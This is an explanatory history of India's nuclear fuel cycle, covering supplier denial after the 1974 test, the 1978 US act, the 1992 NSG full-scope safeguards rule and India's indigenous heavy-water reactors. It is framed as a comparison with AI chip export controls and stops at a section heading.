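# India's nuclear fuel cycle: supplier denial after 1974, the 2008 exception, and the comparison with AI chips

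## What is a nuclear fuel cycle, and what had India built by 1974?

India's nuclear fuel cycle is the chain of mines, factories and reactors that turns uranium into electricity and, at some of the same sites, into material for nuclear weapons. India started building it in the 1950s with help from Canada, the United States, Britain and others. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device whose plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor. Suppliers then withdrew and organised to restrict nuclear trade, and for most of the next 34 years India largely had to make its own reactors, heavy water and fuel. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a body of exporting states that decides by consensus, reopened civil nuclear trade with India, although India had kept its weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Few countries have been refused a strategic technology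 for so long, which makes India a natural comparison for countries that today cannot buy the advanced chips needed for the most capable AI systems.

### From ore to spent fuel

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 is fissile, meaning a slow neutron can split its nucleus. Each split releases heat and two or three more neutrons. If on average one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself, and engineers call the reactor critical. Uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons instead of splitting, and some of it turns into plutonium-239, which is also fissile.

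The fuel cycle begins at a mine. A mill then crushes the ore and extracts a uranium concentrate. A conversion plant purifies the concentrate and turns it into uranium hexafluoride, a gas, if it will be enriched, or into an oxide or metal if it will not. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to a few per cent for most power reactors. A fabrication plant then shapes the uranium into fuel and seals it in metal. After months or years in a reactor, the fuel comes out as spent fuel, which is still mostly uranium-238 but also contains intensely radioactive waste and a little plutonium. The owner can store the spent fuel or reprocess it, which means dissolving it in acid and chemically separating the plutonium and leftover uranium for further use.

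### Enriched uranium or heavy water

Every country that wants reactors has to decide how to deal with that 0.7%. Slow neutrons are much likelier to split uranium-235 than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. Ordinary water does this well, but it also absorbs so many neutrons that natural uranium cannot keep a reaction going in it. One remedy is to enrich the uranium. The other is to leave the uranium alone and replace the water with heavy water, made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs very few neutrons. (Graphite works with natural uranium as well, but India did not take that route for power.)

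A country that chooses enriched uranium but has no enrichment plant must buy fuel abroad for as long as its reactors run, so a supplier who cuts it off can shut them down within a few years. A country that chooses heavy water needs one large delivery before start-up and modest top-ups afterwards, and it can mine its own uranium if it has any. Cutting off its supplies mostly stops it from starting new reactors, until it learns to make heavy water.

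India chose the pressurised heavy-water reactor (PHWR) in 1964. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*, an industry reference page, gives three reasons: the design used less natural uranium than the American alternative, it needed no enrichment, and Indian workshops could build it because it holds its fuel in many narrow pressure tubes instead of one huge steel vessel. In *India's Atomic Energy Programme* (1979), Sethna, then chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, emphasised that India could run the system from its own resources. He added that such reactors produce a good deal of plutonium for later use.

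### Why the same plants serve electricity and weapons

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or uranium enriched to roughly 90%. A plant that enriches uranium for power reactors can, with some rearrangement, enrich it to that level. A reprocessing plant can supply plutonium for either power stations or weapons. The main technical difference is how long the fuel stays in the reactor, since a short stay gives the purer plutonium-239 that weapon designers prefer. A research reactor suits that purpose well because removing its fuel early doesn't interrupt an electricity supply.

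The overlap between peaceful and military atomic work was already recognised by the late 1940s. Abraham and Ramana quote a 1946 American government report that called the two "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". They also recall a 1948 debate on India's first atomic energy law, in which a member asked why secrecy should cover peaceful research as well. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru answered, "I do not know how to distinguish between the two". In *Ploughshares and Swords*, a history of the Indian programme, Sarkar (2022) argues that its leaders deliberately kept the programme's purpose ambiguous. They wanted what Sarkar calls freedom of action, and a large programme with many foreign partners and many kinds of equipment kept both uses open.

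International safeguards address this overlap. A plant's operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check them against their own measurements, using seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion to weapons early enough for other governments to react, but they have no power to stop one. Accounting also has a margin of error. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a US diplomatic cable, reports that Canada's nuclear regulator thought in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

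Safeguards can cover a particular plant or shipment, usually because the seller insisted, or all of a country's nuclear material, in which case they are called full-scope safeguards. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had tested in October 1964. Any other state may join only by giving up nuclear explosives and accepting full-scope safeguards. India, which tested seven years after the cutoff, could join only on these terms.

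By 1974 India had already refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Indian Nuclear Program* (2018), India accused the nuclear powers of "atomic collusion" and objected in particular that the treaty did not distinguish between military and peaceful explosions. India was less isolated then than it later became. The World Nuclear Association's *India, China & NPT* counts 94 signatories in May 1974, of which 79 had ratified, compared with 191 members now. France and China had not joined either.

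### What India had, and from whom

By May 1974 India had some capability at nearly every step of the fuel cycle except enrichment. Most of the dates below come from *India Nuclear Milestones*, a chronology by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons-related exports.

| Plant | Purpose | Start | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apsara, Trombay | 1 MW research reactor | 1956 | British fuel; extent of other help disputed |
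| Uranium Metal Plant, Trombay | Metal for reactor fuel | 1959 | None, by India's account |
| CIRUS, Trombay | 40 MW research reactor | 1960 | Canadian reactor, American heavy water |
| Nangal | Heavy water | 1962 | German-built |
| Trombay plutonium plant | Reprocessing | 1964 | None, by India's account; disputed |
| Jaduguda | Uranium mine and mill | 1967 | None listed |
| Nuclear Fuel Complex, Hyderabad | Fuel fabrication | Founded 1968 | None listed |
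| Tarapur 1 and 2 | Power reactors, about 200 MWe each as built | 1969 | American reactors and enriched fuel |
| Rajasthan 1 | Heavy-water power reactor | 1972–73 | Canadian design and major equipment |

Tarapur, north of Bombay, was the exception to India's preference for natural uranium. General Electric built its two boiling-water reactors under a turnkey contract, in which the supplier hands over a finished plant. According to Sethna, India bought a proven design because it wanted to show quickly that nuclear power could pay. The reactors depended on enriched uranium that the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply. India did not develop its own enrichment because, as Sethna put it, a commercial enrichment plant made no economic sense for a single power station with a lifetime fuel agreement. The reactors were also under IAEA safeguards.

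For the Rajasthan station, Canada supplied the major equipment and a design modelled on its own Douglas Point reactor, while Indian organisations handled construction and made half of the first fuel load. Imports made up 45% of the first unit by value. The unit started up in 1972, according to the World Nuclear Association, but the Wisconsin Project says it had been in operation since 1973 and Sethna says since 1975. A second unit was still under construction when India exploded its nuclear device in 1974. Both units came with safeguards, but inspectors could not take back the drawings and shop-floor experience that India had gained from them.

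Sources disagree about how much of the rest was Indian. Sethna says that India began the Trombay plutonium plant in 1961 without any foreign collaboration, finished it in 1964 as the fifth country with such a plant, and paid less than half the estimated cost of a similar one abroad. Leventhal (2005), in the talk *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, says that a secret consortium of American and European companies supplied it. Leventhal had investigated the matter as a US Senate staff member in the 1970s, but the talk names none of the companies, and its purpose was to argue against a nuclear deal with India. Sethna was writing to promote Indian self-reliance. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since Indian engineers could have built and run a plant that contained a good deal of foreign design work and equipment. There is a smaller disagreement about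 the Apsara reactor, which Sethna says was Indian except for its fuel and Sarkar calls British-supplied.

India's power stations depended heavily on foreign suppliers, but once CIRUS was running, plutonium production at Trombay no longer needed any shipments from abroad. India made the reactor's fuel at Trombay, got heavy water from Nangal, and could separate the plutonium a short distance from the reactor.

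### The promises attached to CIRUS

Canada gave India the reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme. Under the agreement of 28 April 1956, summarised in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of designing and manufacturing the reactor and supervising its installation, and India provided the site, local labour and materials. India promised to use "the reactor and any products resulting from its use" for peaceful purposes only, and "products" plainly includes plutonium.

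The heavy water came from the United States. The US Atomic Energy Commission had already authorised the sale of 10 short tons when it approved another 11. At $28 a pound, the 21 tons cost about $1.2 million. The commission found that the additional sale was "in the interest of the national security". India could use the water only in its research reactor programme and could not pass it on to another country. According to Schneider's cable, India promised that the water was for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes".

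The suppliers did not get a way to check how India used the reactor and heavy water. *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (National Security Archive, 2011), a collection of declassified documents, describes the safeguards on both as weak. In another document held by the National Security Archive, a Canadian official said that the 1956 agreement had no safeguards at all because the two governments had negotiated it before anyone stressed them, and that Canada was then unable to add them in a supplementary agreement. The suppliers therefore had to rely on India's commitment to "peaceful" use, a term the parties had left undefined.

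For several years before the 1974 test, India disagreed with the United States and Canada about whether using plutonium from CIRUS in an explosive could count as peaceful. In 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not consider such use peaceful, whatever the explosive was for. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau of Canada gave a similar warning after India stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production. India held that "any peaceful purposes" included explosions. In February 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau predicted that India would probably call a test peaceful and say that it was consistent with the agreements.

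### The test of 18 May 1974

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded and led the Indian programme, said in October 1964 that India could build a bomb within 18 months of deciding to. China tested its first bomb less than two weeks later. In November Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri told parliament that Bhabha had persuaded him of the value of nuclear devices for digging tunnels and clearing mountains. American and Soviet weapons laboratories were already promoting "peaceful nuclear explosions" for the same sort of engineering. Bhabha tried to get American help through the US programme, Project Plowshare, but the United States declined.

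Indira Gandhi, prime minister since 1966, approved the test in September 1972. About 75 scientists under Raja Ramanna, the head of the Trombay research centre, designed and built the device, which used conventional explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it went critical. The Indian Army dug a 330-foot shaft at Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert, and the device exploded there at 8:05 a.m. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History puts the yield at 8 kilotons of TNT, while the Wisconsin Project puts it at 8 to 12. All India Radio announced an explosion "for peaceful purposes".

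India's claim that the test was peaceful had no basis in physics, because a device that can move earth can also destroy a city. Abraham and Ramana read the claim as an attempt to reconcile the test with India's promise on CIRUS. Ramanna later conceded that "the Pokhran test was a bomb" and "not all that peaceful". The claim was stronger legally, because India had argued since the 1960s that peaceful explosions were a separate category, and governments with their own peaceful explosion programmes could not easily deny it. Schneider reviewed India's public statements on the day of the test and found that officials had spoken of studies under way and had not lied: "We find no dissimulation here." But both suppliers had explicitly rejected India's interpretation before the test, so India knew what they would say.

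A second argument, that American heavy water might not have been used to make the plutonium, was weaker. According to Leventhal, the State Department told the Senate in 1976 that the water had leaked away at 10% a year and was gone within ten years. Even at that rate, about 35% would remain after ten years, because each year's loss is a tenth of what is left. Canada put the loss at under 1% a year, which would leave more than 90%. Three decades later, the official American position was still that no "conclusive answer" was possible, as Robert Joseph of the State Department told senators in Electricity Forum's *United States aims to set aside India reactor controversy*. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project called that "flatly wrong". If the Canadian figure is right, Milhollin has the stronger case about the water, and the only real uncertainty is what "peaceful" meant.

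### A plan from 1954

India had planned to build a complete fuel cycle for twenty years before the 1974 test. Bhabha set out a three-stage programme in November 1954, at a conference in New Delhi on the peaceful development of atomic energy. Nehru spoke there on the 26th, and the Permanent Mission of India to the UN reproduces his speech. The first stage uses natural-uranium reactors, and the second uses breeder reactors fuelled with plutonium produced in the first. The third uses thorium, a metal that is not fissile but becomes a fissile form of uranium when it absorbs neutrons. The government formally adopted the plan in 1958.

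Bhabha's reason was the size of India's reserves, which he put at more than 500,000 tons of thorium and less than a tenth as much known uranium. A programme that stopped at uranium would therefore be small. Official interest in thorium began even earlier. Sarkar describes how India held back exports of monazite, the beach sand that contains thorium, to obtain a processing plant, and how Nehru opened a French-built one in December 1952.

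Scarce uranium can explain why Bhabha drew up the plan in 1954, but trade bans cannot, because there were none then or in 1964, when India chose the PHWR and opened its plutonium plant. Accounts of the programme often combine the two causes. The World Nuclear Association, for instance, attributes India's thorium fuel cycle to "earlier trade bans and lack of indigenous uranium". The bans may well explain why India kept to the plan for so long and why it had to build the later stages with so little help, but those claims need evidence from after 1974.

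## What was India denied after 1974, and by whom?

Different governments banned nuclear trade with India at different times. Canada stopped helping within days of the 1974 test. The United States stopped supplying reactor fuel in the early 1980s. The suppliers as a group did not agree on a general ban until 1992, and that ban had exceptions, which Russia used.

### Canada stops work

On 22 May 1974, four days after India's nuclear test, Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, announced that Canada had suspended shipments of nuclear equipment and material to India. Sharp had also told Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the state company behind the Rajasthan reactors, to stop working with the Indians. Canadian staff stopped work at Rajasthan 2, which did not start up until 1981, according to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster* (2016), a reprint of a 1996 report by Canadian anti-nuclear campaigners.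 Work also halted on a heavy water plant at Kota, a serious loss because India's new power reactors could not start without heavy water. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) says that nobody in India had analysed beforehand how foreign governments would react or what an embargo would do to the power programme.

At first Canada only suspended nuclear co-operation with India. In December 1974 the Canadian cabinet approved new conditions for nuclear exports. A buyer had to promise not to use Canadian items in any nuclear explosive, including "peaceful" ones, and had to get Canada's consent before reprocessing Canadian material. The two governments negotiated for another year and a half, but India would accept safeguards only on the two Rajasthan reactors. Canada formally ended co-operation on 18 May 1976, two years to the day after the test. That December it restricted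 nuclear trade to countries that had joined the NPT or made an equivalent commitment, which meant accepting full-scope safeguards. Canada therefore had its own version of the 1992 rule about 15 years before that rule was adopted.

Canadian officials told a parliamentary committee that IAEA inspectors kept visiting the two Rajasthan reactors after Canada left (Canadian House of Commons, *Evidence*, 1998). They also said that after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, Canada let India and Pakistan share public safety information through an association of operators of Canadian-type reactors. In 1990 Canada offered both countries limited help, through the IAEA, with urgent safety problems at the reactors it had supplied. Pakistan accepted the offer, but India refused it.

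### What the suppliers agreed in the 1970s

On 31 July 1974, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, and his planning staff came up with the idea of a meeting of nuclear suppliers. The Zangger Committee was already drawing up a "trigger list" of nuclear goods whose export should require safeguards. But the committee existed to interpret the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty and rejected rules based on it. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) reconstructs what happened next, largely from British government archives. The United States invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan to a separate group, which began meeting in London in 1975, grew to 15 members and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

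The members quickly agreed that exports should come with safeguards, but they could not agree on whether a buyer should also have to accept safeguards on all its other nuclear facilities, known as full-scope safeguards. By Britain's count in September 1975, four of the seven governments wanted full-scope safeguards and two more would go along if France did. France refused because it regarded rules tied to the NPT as discriminatory and did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western committee that co-ordinated embargoes against communist countries. British officials tried a compromise they called "contamination", in which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. That failed too, and in late November 1975 France accepted guidelines that left out the full-scope question.

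The IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254, under the title *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). Four of the paragraphs matter most for India:

- Paragraph 2 requires a government assurance that excludes "any nuclear explosive device". This closed the gap that India had used when it called its test peaceful.
- Paragraph 4 says that suppliers should transfer trigger-list items "only when covered by IAEA safeguards". The safeguards attach to the items.
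- Paragraph 6 extends the same conditions to plants that a buyer later builds with transferred technology, but only plants for reprocessing, enrichment or heavy water. It does not mention reactors, so it did not reach the PHWRs that India was copying from the Canadian design.
- Paragraph 7 asks suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling sensitive plants, technology and weapons-usable material.

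Under these rules, a supplier could sell India a power reactor if India promised not to use it for explosives and allowed inspections of that reactor, even while India kept running CIRUS and its plutonium plant without inspections. The text of the rules therefore doesn't fit the common account, given by Dennis Riches in his introduction to the DiaNuke reprint, that Canada and other nations imposed sanctions on India "through the Nuclear Suppliers Group" for two decades after the test. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a briefing for American legislators, says more carefully that the United States created the group in response to India's test, halted its own exports a few years later, and worked to persuade other countries to do the same.

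Some members wanted stricter conditions than the guidelines required. In letters published with the guidelines, Poland and Czechoslovakia said they would supply only countries that had all their nuclear activity under safeguards. The Soviet Union promised to keep pressing for that principle, which it called "a necessary condition for ensuring effective safeguards", but it sold to India on looser terms. According to the Wisconsin Project, it agreed in September 1976 to supply 256 tons of heavy water for the Rajasthan station, and an Indian spokesperson confirmed in 1983 that 131 tons had arrived. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives a total of 200 tonnes and says that the first 50 came without safeguards.

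The group met in September 1977 to approve publication and did not meet again until March 1991. According to Stewart, this was mainly because France feared that developing countries would see further meetings as the suppliers ganging up on them, and because the new Carter administration cared most about reprocessing, which it preferred to take up in a separate international study. India was not yet the obvious outsider. In November 1975 the members had discussed extending participation to developing "customer" countries, a category that might have included India and Pakistan.

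Even when the NSG is active, it has no power to cut off a country's supplies. According to its own history, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Australia* (1997), the group "does not take decisions on licence applications as a group". Each government decides under its own law, and American law mattered most for India in the late 1970s.

### Tarapur and the American law of 1978

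The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act became law on 10 March 1978. It barred exports of nuclear material, reactors and sensitive technology to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless all of that state's peaceful nuclear activities were under IAEA safeguards. According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 2157*, the condition applied only to export applications filed more than 18 months after the act (September 1979), or to those whose first shipment would come at least 24 months after it (March 1980).

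The American act was a serious problem for Tarapur, because the 1963 fuel agreement was meant to run for 30 years. The safeguards on Tarapur's two reactors would have satisfied the NSG guidelines, but they did not satisfy the act, because India had other plants that it would not open to inspectors. Business India (1993) describes this as applying the act retroactively, which is a reasonable description of its effect on a 15-year-old agreement.

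President Jimmy Carter tried to keep supplying India with uranium fuel while American diplomats negotiated over wider safeguards. In April 1978 he overruled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses nuclear exports, and ordered the sale of just over eight tonnes, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. India applied for 19.8 tonnes more in September 1978 and for a similar amount a year later. The administration delayed both requests until May 1980, then decided to grant them. A State Department official told The Christian Science Monitor that a major reason was that the US wanted closer ties with India, given the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran (*India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium*, 1980).

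By then both deadlines had passed. The administration argued in a letter to the NRC that the act's condition did not apply, because the export had been "reasonably planned to occur" before 10 March 1980. India had asked in good time, and much of the delay was American. Opponents, whose argument is also in the NRC's files, said the administration had changed its position. Soon after the act passed, Joseph Nye, then the State Department official responsible for non-proliferation, had told two congressional committees that a recipient must have all its peaceful activities under safeguards "within two years". The opponents seem to have had the better case on the plain wording of the act, since the test is when the first export would occur. The commissioners voted unanimously against the shipment.

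Carter could override the commission again unless both chambers of Congress voted to disapprove. On 24 September 1980 the Senate refused to do so by 48 votes to 46. An *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian quotes a newspaper account of Carter telephoning wavering senators from Air Force One. The debate was not always well informed. The League of Conservation Voters wrote in *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980), its scorecard of senators' votes, that India would not let other nations inspect Tarapur, although Tarapur was one of the few places in India that inspectors did visit.

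The vote covered only those 38 tons. Any later application would clearly fall under the act, and India still refused full-scope safeguards. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply of fuel and the United States would not object. American deliveries ended permanently in 1983, according to Business India, ten years before the agreement was due to expire.

France was free to take over as supplier because it had no law like the American one and the NSG guidelines called for safeguards only on the fuel and the reactors. The United States had given up its position as supplier without getting inspectors into any more Indian plants. Spare parts were harder to replace than fuel. Business India says an American embargo on spares led India to lower each reactor's rating from 210 MW to 160 MW, a cut of nearly a quarter.

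### The rule of 1992

Two things changed at the start of the 1990s. After the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member that had bought much of what it needed from abroad. France decided in 1991 to join the treaty and did so in August 1992, which removed the objection that had blocked full-scope safeguards since 1975. Many suppliers already required these safeguards under national policy, but British officials quoted by Stewart thought that "the terms varied and implementation has been patchy".

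On 3 April 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Warsaw and adopted the policy printed in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992). Under it, a supplier should not authorise the transfer of trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has an agreement with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities. India counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT's definition. The rule affected very few countries. Canadian officials told the House of Commons in 1998 that only India, Pakistan, Israel and Cuba still had safeguards on particular plants instead of on everything.

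So the general bar on nuclear trade with India dates from April 1992, though the members wrote it into the guidelines later. The revised edition that the IAEA issued in July 1992, again called *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1992), still has the old paragraph 4, which requires safeguards only on the items supplied. The new paragraph appears in the August 1993 edition, whose French version is titled *Communications reçues de certains Etats membres concernant les directives applicables à l'exportation* (1993).

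The Warsaw meeting also extended controls to dual-use goods, which have both industrial and nuclear uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) announced a list of some 65 such items. These controls mattered for a country building its own plants, because a buyer who cannot get a finished centrifuge or reactor can often still buy the machine tools and components to make one.

The new rule had two exceptions. In "exceptional cases", suppliers could still send a safeguarded plant items they judged essential for its safe operation. The rule also did not apply to existing agreements and contracts, which the 1993 text defines as those made on or before 3 April 1992.

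### Kudankulam and the search for Tarapur's fuel

The exception for old contracts saved the largest foreign project in India. In 1988 the Soviet Union had agreed to build two 1,000 MW reactors at Kudankulam, in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. These were VVERs, a Soviet design that uses ordinary water and enriched fuel, and each would produce several times as much power as any reactor India then had. The 1978 guidelines allowed the sale as long as the reactors were under safeguards. Because the agreement predated the 1992 rule change, Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's commitments, could carry it out.

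It is less clear that the exception was meant for this. According to the Wisconsin Project, builders did not break ground until March 2002, almost ten years after the rule came in. The Warsaw statement had stressed the importance of bringing all supplies into line with the new policy, and the 1993 text committed suppliers to seek full-scope safeguards under old agreements as soon as possible. Stewart records concern within the group in 1994 that Russia was not keeping its commitments in supplying India with enriched uranium and a power plant. But the text set no deadline for starting work, and the 1988 agreement predated April 1992, so Russia was within the wording of the rule.

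Tarapur was in a worse position because the 1963 agreement expired in 1993, ending the arrangement under which France supplied fuel in place of the United States. In 1994 France stopped deliveries and said it would resume them only if India accepted full-scope safeguards. India turned to China, which had not yet joined the NSG and so was not bound by its safeguards rule. The first Chinese shipment arrived in January 1995.

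When India needed fuel again, in August 2000, Russia agreed to supply 58 tonnes. Russia was a member of the NSG and had no old contract for Tarapur to rely on, so it used the safety exception. The United States and European members objected, but Russia delivered the fuel in 2001. Alexander Rumyantsev, the head of Russia's atomic energy agency, later defended the sale on the ground that "India at that time had no fuel". The argument is weak because a reactor that runs out of fuel has to shut down, which stops it generating electricity but is not in itself dangerous. If a lack of fuel counts as a safety problem, the exception covers almost any fuel sale to a safeguarded reactor.

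Russia seems to have recognized the difficulty. In December 2004 Rumyantsev announced that Russia would supply no more fuel to Tarapur because of its NSG commitments. In March 2006, while the United States was negotiating its own nuclear agreement with India, Russia invoked the safety exception a second time and agreed to resume supply. The guidelines had not changed in the meantime, but Russia probably now expected other NSG members to react differently.

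Over about 40 years, Tarapur got its fuel from the United States, France, China and Russia. The first three each stopped supplying it, and at least once India came close to running out. India never accepted full-scope safeguards in exchange for fuel.

### Sanctions after the 1998 tests

India tested again in May 1998, with five underground explosions over three days, and this time it called them weapons tests. President Bill Clinton imposed economic sanctions, which American law made almost automatic. The World Bank postponed $865 million in loans. Japan also imposed sanctions. Canada recalled its high commissioner and banned military exports to India, while Russia refused to impose sanctions.

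These measures added little to the nuclear embargo, because the 1992 rule had already stopped most of the trade, but they had more effect on the rest of Indian industry. In November 1998 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to about 200 Indian organisations for suspected involvement in nuclear or missile work. A retired professor of international relations argues in the Indian newspaper The Statesman that the American ban on dual-use technology hurt India more than the economic sanctions did.

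Governments soon began to lift the sanctions. The United States dropped its opposition to World Bank loans in February 1999 and took 51 organisations off its list that December. Canada ended its economic sanctions in March 2001. President George W. Bush waived the remaining American sanctions in September 2001, the month of the attacks on New York and Washington, and Japan followed in October. The harshest general sanctions had lasted little more than three years. The 1992 rule continued to apply to India until the NSG exempted the country in 2008.

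### Who refused what, and what India used instead

The table lists what India was refused and what replaced it. The heavy water entry is the least certain because part of the supply was secret. The Wisconsin Project says that between 1982 and 1987 India smuggled in heavy water from the Soviet Union, China and Norway through a German broker. Nuclear Weapon Archive puts the covert imports at more than 180 tonnes by the end of 1983, but the shipments it lists add up to only about 80.

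| Input | Supplier that refused | Date of denial | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with Rajasthan 2 | Canada | Suspended May 1974, ended May 1976 | Indian engineers; reactor started in 1981 |
| Help with the Kota heavy water plant | Canada | May 1974 | Indian engineers; plant opened in 1985 |
| Heavy water | Canada | May 1974 | Soviet sales from 1976, smuggled supplies, later Indian plants |
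| Spare parts for Tarapur | United States | After the 1974 test and the 1978 act | No full substitute; India ran the reactors at lower power |
| Fuel for Tarapur | United States | 1982–83 | France |
| Fuel for Tarapur | France | 1994 | China from 1995, Russia in 2001 |
| Fuel for Tarapur | Russia | December 2004 | Russia again, from 2006 |
| New power reactors | All NSG members | April 1992 | Kudankulam, under the 1988 agreement; Indian-built PHWRs |
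| Dual-use goods for about 200 organisations | United States | November 1998 | No single substitute; the United States eased the ban from December 1999 |

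## How did India make its own reactors, heavy water and enriched uranium?

After 1974 India built nearly all of its new power reactors itself, and until 2013 every reactor it added was a PHWR based on the design it had bought from Canada. It also learned to make heavy water, but only after years of shortage and, strong evidence indicates, some secret purchases. It began enriching uranium late and has done so only on a small scale. Indian officials describe the programme as indigenous, which is accurate for some parts of it but exaggerated for others.

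### Why the PHWR suited a country under embargo

The PHWR needed neither enriched uranium nor a large steel pressure vessel, but it did need heavy water. Vaidyanathan and Kale, two former staff of India's fast-reactor research centre, explain in *India's nuclear power program* (2022) why this looked manageable. Indian industry seemed capable of producing heavy water by chemical means, the Nangal plant was already making about 10 tonnes a year, and Indian engineers knew the technology from the CIRUS research reactor.

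A PHWR needs no large pressure vessel, which mattered about as much as needing no enriched uranium. Only its narrow fuel tubes, which run horizontally through a tank of heavy water called the calandria, have to withstand high pressure. According to the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) at Trombay, the 220 MWe design has 306 tubes and the larger designs have 392. An ordinary engineering workshop can make these tubes one at a time and scrap a bad one without losing the rest. Operators can also refuel the reactor while it runs.

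The design also has drawbacks. Vaidyanathan and Kale attribute the longer-than-average construction times of Indian reactors mainly to the embargo and the complexity of the calandria, which has hundreds of tubes and a separate cooling circuit. A 220 MWe unit also needs about 250 tonnes of heavy water before it can start, equal to 25 years of output from Nangal.

### Rajasthan and Madras

India ordered its first PHWR before Canada had finished the reactor it was modelled on, so there was no operating experience to learn from. India had also been working on its own small 15 MWe prototype, but dropped it in about 1965, believing it could skip this step by learning from the Canadian units. Vaidyanathan and Kale think this was a mistake, because engineers only fully absorb a technology when they build their own design and fix what goes wrong. They blame many of the later faults at Rajasthan and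 Madras on immature Canadian technology.

Trouble making the calandria in Canada and repairing a water tank delayed Rajasthan 1 by three years. Soon after the reactor started, one of the two end shields, which close off the ends of the calandria, began to leak. Radiation ruled out a major repair, so the operators cut the reactor's rating from 220 MWe to 100. Between 1973 and 1978, its yearly output was 9.3% to 44.3% of what it could have produced at full power. It last ran in 2004.

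Construction of Rajasthan 2 began in April 1968, and the reactor was already two years past its planned completion date when the Canadians left in 1974. It took four years to find the right material and manufacturer for the end shields and place the order, and another five to make them. Indian engineers finished the reactor on their own, and this time Indian firms made much of the equipment. It connected to the grid in November 1980 and entered commercial operation in April 1981.

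Vaidyanathan and Kale describe Madras 1, on the coast at Kalpakkam, as the first fully indigenous PHWR, meaning that Indian firms made the components and Indian staff built and commissioned the reactor. But India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) says that the Madras designs and equipment, like Rajasthan's, were largely based on imported units. The changes included a better steel for the second unit's end shields, a pool to condense steam after an accident, and a partial second containment.

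Madras 1 took 14 years to build, including four years waiting for heavy water. The Canadian embargo and the need to bring Indian workshops up to nuclear standards also caused some of the delay. The two Madras units connected to the grid in 1983 and 1985.

In 1989 maintenance staff found pieces of zirconium alloy in the pump filters of both reactors. The manifolds that spread heavy water evenly through the calandria had cracked, and nobody could get inside to replace them. Engineers built a long jointed arm with a gripper, passed it through a 10 cm hole and cleared away the debris. They then reversed the flow, using the old outlet as an inlet, and ran the reactors at half power. Later they converted a few of the tube positions into new inlets. The World Nuclear Association says that refurbishment between 2002 and 2005 restored both units from 170 MWe to 220. Canada's export rules would have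 barred it from helping, and the repair is good evidence that Indian engineers understood the reactors by then.

### The standard design from Narora onward

The first properly Indian 220 MWe design was for Narora, in northern India. The atomic energy department set up a committee to review its safety in 1974, the year of the nuclear test. Indian designers combined the calandria and end shields into one assembly and added a high-pressure emergency cooling system and a full double containment. Earlier reactors shut down in an emergency by draining the heavy water into a tank below the reactor, and the designers replaced this with two independent fast-acting systems. India built twelve reactors of this kind, two each at Narora and Kakrapar and four each at Kaiga and Rajasthan. The last connected to the grid in January 2011.

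Narora 1 connected to the grid in July 1989 and had India's worst nuclear power accident in 1993. Turbine blades snapped, the turbine shook apart, and escaping hydrogen and oil caught fire. The fire burned through the cables that carried backup diesel power to the pumps. Both sets ran close together for a short stretch near the reactor building, against the design rules. The station was without power for 17 hours. Operators shut the reactor down by hand and kept the core cool by using diesel fire pumps to feed water to the steam generators. The core was not damaged and no radioactivity escaped, but repairs took a year and a half.

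The next setback was in civil engineering. On 13 May 1994, during construction of Kaiga 1, the underside of the inner containment dome peeled away and fell. Work stopped on four reactors, Kaiga 1 and 2 and Rajasthan 3 and 4, until the regulator approved a new dome design.

Vaidyanathan and Kale accept the embargo as an excuse for delays up to Narora. They are surprised that the next six reactors also ran well behind schedule, even though the design was standard by then. The cost of Kaiga 1 and 2 rose from 7.31 billion rupees to 21.07 billion, about a third of which was interest during construction.

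### Tarapur's 540 MWe units and the 700 MWe series

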